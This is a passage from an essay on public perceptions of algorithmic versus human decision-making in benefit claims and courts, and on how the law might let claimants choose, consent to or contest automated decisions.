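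The gap is also fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation judging by the published standard errors, so many people who read about the algorithm gave it a better rating than others gave the judge. The type of case mattered more. In the first study, an algorithm that passed a prison sentence averaged about 4.4, while a human who refused the camera refund averaged 3.6. The gap was not significantly wider for the prison sentence than for the camera, although lawmakers tend to insist on a human most firmly when the stakes are high.

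Chen and colleagues also estimated why people preferred the human. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the sense that he had a chance to speak for only 2%. If this is right, much of the gap might close once people saw good evidence that a machine was accurate. But the estimate depends on strong assumptions that nobody can check, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign beliefs. Nearly a third of the gap also remains unexplained, and some of that may be a simple preference for a person.

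None of the participants had their own case at stake. They also took part in 2020 and 2021, before chatbots became common, and 72% of American adults have now used an AI tool. However, more recent experiments have had similar results. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach tested 4,250 people on three kinds of public decision and found that giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer.

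### A cheap way to seem fair

Giving a human the final say closes the perceived fairness gap between human and algorithmic decisions more easily than a hearing does. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (2026), Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues asked 7,651 people about decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision. Human review eliminated the gap even when the reviewer hardly looked at the case. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated such mixed decisions much like human ones.

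This is a problem for anyone who treats public approval as evidence that a procedure is fair. Ilse's agency could satisfy most people by having a caseworker spend forty seconds on each refusal, but that would help Ilse very little. People may assume that a reviewer with the final say uses that power, and a short description of the procedure gives them no reason to doubt it.

The human review reassured white and conservative participants completely, but Black liberals only partly, possibly because people who distrust judges are less reassured by a judge's approval. That explanation would also fit a 2024 American study, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), in which people generally preferred human judges but members of ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

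### What people object to

Ratings don't show what people dislike about an automated decision. For *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues asked 19 people in a British city to think aloud about invented cases, such as a loan refusal or a missed promotion. Some found the process impersonal, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Others objected to judging a person by what similar people had done, or thought the system should have asked more questions. One participant said that a man in one case deserved his result by the computer model's standards, but that in court she would argue that nobody knew his circumstances.

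Only some of these complaints are specific to machines. A better form could include more questions, and human officials also judge people by what similar people have done. The study had no human decision-maker for comparison, so it can't show whether a clerk who gave the same reasons would have seemed just as cold.

Binns and colleagues also tested four styles of explanation online. When 325 people each saw a single style or no explanation, the style made little difference to how fair they found the decision. When another 65 people saw all four styles for the same case, they liked one style least, a comparison with a similar past customer. They preferred to learn what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A claimant normally gets one letter in one style, though, so the first result is closer to her situation.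 (With only 65 people per style, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in the bail experiment.)

### Whether the preference is a bias

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer a human to an algorithm that generally does better, although some use the term even when nobody knows which does better. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list several causes:

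- People want to stay in control.
- They have a moral or emotional reaction against being judged by an algorithm.
- They believe that some experts know things an algorithm doesn't.
- They don't know why algorithms perform well.
- They forgive a human mistake more readily than an algorithm's.

Only the fourth is plainly an error. The third is sometimes true, and it can even make sense to forgive a caseworker's mistake more readily than a software error, which can affect far more people.

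In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Woods calls the preference for human decision-makers a bias that harms people, and cites studies in which patients chose a human doctor even after hearing that the machine was more effective. He thinks the question is whether an algorithm outperforms the current method, and that law and policy should help people ask it. He points out that Arizona's governor stopped Uber's self-driving tests after a fatal crash, but announced no special measures over the 1,010 people who died that year in crashes with human drivers on the state's roads. A fair comparison would need deaths per mile, however, since human drivers covered vastly more miles.

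Woods is right that people are biased if they want a human only because they wrongly think humans are more accurate. The bail experiment suggests that beliefs about accuracy explain a good part of the gap. But wanting something other than accuracy isn't a bias. Most people would rather hear of a relative's death from a police officer at the door than from an automated message, even if the message were always accurate. Woods accepts that patients who feel doctors treat them with dignity may benefit from having a human decide.

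### Being heard by somebody

Research on human courts supports the idea that a hearing has value in itself. People tend to find a procedure fairer if they can state their view, even when it has little influence on the result, because the opportunity acknowledges them as members of the community. Stating their view has this effect only if they feel that somebody has listened. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron similarly argues that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

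The bail experiment complicates this argument, since a hearing before an algorithm also raised the ratings. But it may not show that a chance to speak is enough without a person to listen. The participants only read that John had spoken to a computer, and the story described the algorithm as able to evaluate his credibility and emotions, so they may have assumed that it understood him as a judge would.

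More importantly, people can feel heard without being heard. Suppose Ilse spends twenty minutes on the phone describing her bad days to a sympathetic voice, then learns that it was a recording and that nobody kept the call. She felt respected at the time, but she would be right to feel cheated. A judge who let her talk after making up his mind would fail her in the same way. Software that used what she said to decide her claim would treat her better than the recording did. Whether it would have heard her depends on whether listening requires a mind or only an accurate response to what she said, which surveys can't answer.

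If being heard by a person has this value, Ilse may reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of a wrong refusal to get it. That doesn't mean everyone else should have to, and as Huq points out, some claimants would find a human hearing humiliating. The case for letting people choose is therefore stronger than the case for giving everyone a human, at least where the person choosing bears most of the risk. The case for choice is weaker for bail, where a mistaken release can hurt someone who had no say.

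### Three ways to choose

The law could let Ilse opt out before a machine decides, require her consent to automation, or let her contest the result afterwards. If she does nothing, a human decides her case under the consent rule, and the machine's decision stands under the other two.

| | If she does nothing | What she needs to know | Main cost of getting a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opting out | the machine decides | that a machine will otherwise decide | a longer wait for a decision |
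| Consenting | a person decides | what she would be agreeing to | a longer wait if she refuses |
| Contesting | the machine's refusal stands | that she can ask, and by when | loss of income until the review |

Many people do nothing, as the 6% response rate in the Los Angeles debt cases shows. If 60 of 1,000 claimants returned a form about automation, an opt-out rule would leave at least 940 with an automated decision, while a consent rule would leave at least 940 with a caseworker. The agency could claim to have respected everyone's choice under either rule. The surveys and experiments above recorded opinions about imagined decisions, so they don't show how often people ask for a human when they can.

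Claimants can't choose unless they know that a machine is involved. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers. Disclosure may not be enough for an informed choice, though. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. A useful notice would tell Ilse how long each route takes, how often each wrongly refuses people like her, and whether she can change her mind. It could leave out how the software works.

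Contesting has one advantage over the other two, because a person already knows the result when she decides whether she needs a human. But Huq warns that the people who contest aren't always the ones with the best cases.

### What makes the choice real

An agency can offer people a human decision but make that choice almost worthless by employing too few caseworkers. Suppose 1,000 people file claims each month and 300 of them ask for a caseworker, but the agency has only enough caseworkers to decide 200 claims a month. The queue grows by 100 a month. After a year it holds 1,200 people, and a new claimant who wants a human decision has to wait six months, while an automated one takes two days. Someone without savings can't wait that long, so she will accept the automated decision. The agency may then report that most people prefer automated decisions.

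Choosing a human decision-maker should also not count against a person. If claimants with weak cases ask for a human more often, a caseworker may start to treat every such request as a warning sign. Honest claimants would then avoid asking, and anyone who still asked would look even more suspicious. The agency could prevent this by also giving its caseworkers some randomly chosen claims, without marking which claimants had asked for a human.

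Finally, the human has to be an alternative to the machine. If the caseworker who receives Ilse's file sees the score of 71 at the top of the screen, Ilse has waited six months for a decision still made with the machine's help. An opt-out should remove the score unless she asks to keep it.

### Choosing the machine

If Ilse may refuse a machine, perhaps she should also be able to refuse a human. The Harris figures suggest that many people would do so, especially those with bad experiences of the courts. A defendant who expects a judge to be prejudiced has a serious reason to prefer software if it is less prejudiced. A rule that made him accept the judge for the sake of his own dignity would be hard to defend to him.

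But a right to one kind of judge doesn't automatically include a right to refuse it. In American federal courts, a defendant can give up a jury trial only if the prosecutor and the judge agree. There is good reason for a similar limit on choosing a machine judge, since most lawsuits have another side, whose wish for a human judge deserves equal respect.

Letting claimants choose between a judge and a machine would also change the results. Suppose each would grant 50 of 100 appeals, but only 30 appeals would be granted by both. If every claimant could predict which would favour her, 70 would win, even though neither the judge nor the machine would grant more than 50 of the 100. Claimants with lawyers would predict best, especially if the lawyers could run the appeal through the software first. Requiring everyone to choose before anyone can test a case would reduce the problem, but this would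 be hard to enforce if the model were widely available.

Letting people choose the machine also has a public downside. If everyone who distrusted the judges chose it, the courts would hear fewer complaints from the people they treat worst, and two tiers of justice could develop even though nobody was forced into either. For a benefit claim, it would be safer to let Ilse submit the machine's opinion to the judge, who would have to explain any disagreement with it. She would get some protection against a prejudiced judge, and the judge would still have to decide.

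### A hearing that comes too late

A right to a human hearing may be of little use if the hearing is three years away. Article 6 of the European Convention and Article 47 of the EU's Charter both require a hearing "within a reasonable time", so a state can't fully comply just by offering a human judge eventually. When deciding whether a delay is reasonable, the Strasbourg court considers, among other things, what is at stake for the person, which for Ilse is her income.

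Delay also makes a human hearing less valuable. By the third year, Ilse can't remember exactly how many days she spent in bed the spring she applied. Her son has moved away, and the doctor who examined her has retired. The judge can still listen to her, but has less evidence than a caseworker would have had in the first month. If she wins, the agency can pay the arrears, but she won't get back the flat she lost while waiting.

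This doesn't make a quick machine decision an adequate substitute, because the state could also hire more judges. Automation might not shorten the wait either. In a poll for the National Center for State Courts, an American body that supports state courts, only 31% of respondents believed that AI would help those courts work faster and more efficiently, according to 2Civility's *NCSC Survey Finds Public Trust in State Courts Remains Strong*. The respondents may be too pessimistic, but software that drafts claims also adds cases to the queue.

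A state that can't provide enough judges soon could let software make a provisional award. If the software found in Ilse's favour, she would receive the benefit until a judge heard the case. If it found against her, she would lose nothing and keep her place in the queue. The state would pay some people who turned out not to qualify, and would recover little of that money. It would also have less reason to provide more judges quickly, because claimants with a provisional award would stop complaining about the delay. Those without one would still be waiting for a judge.
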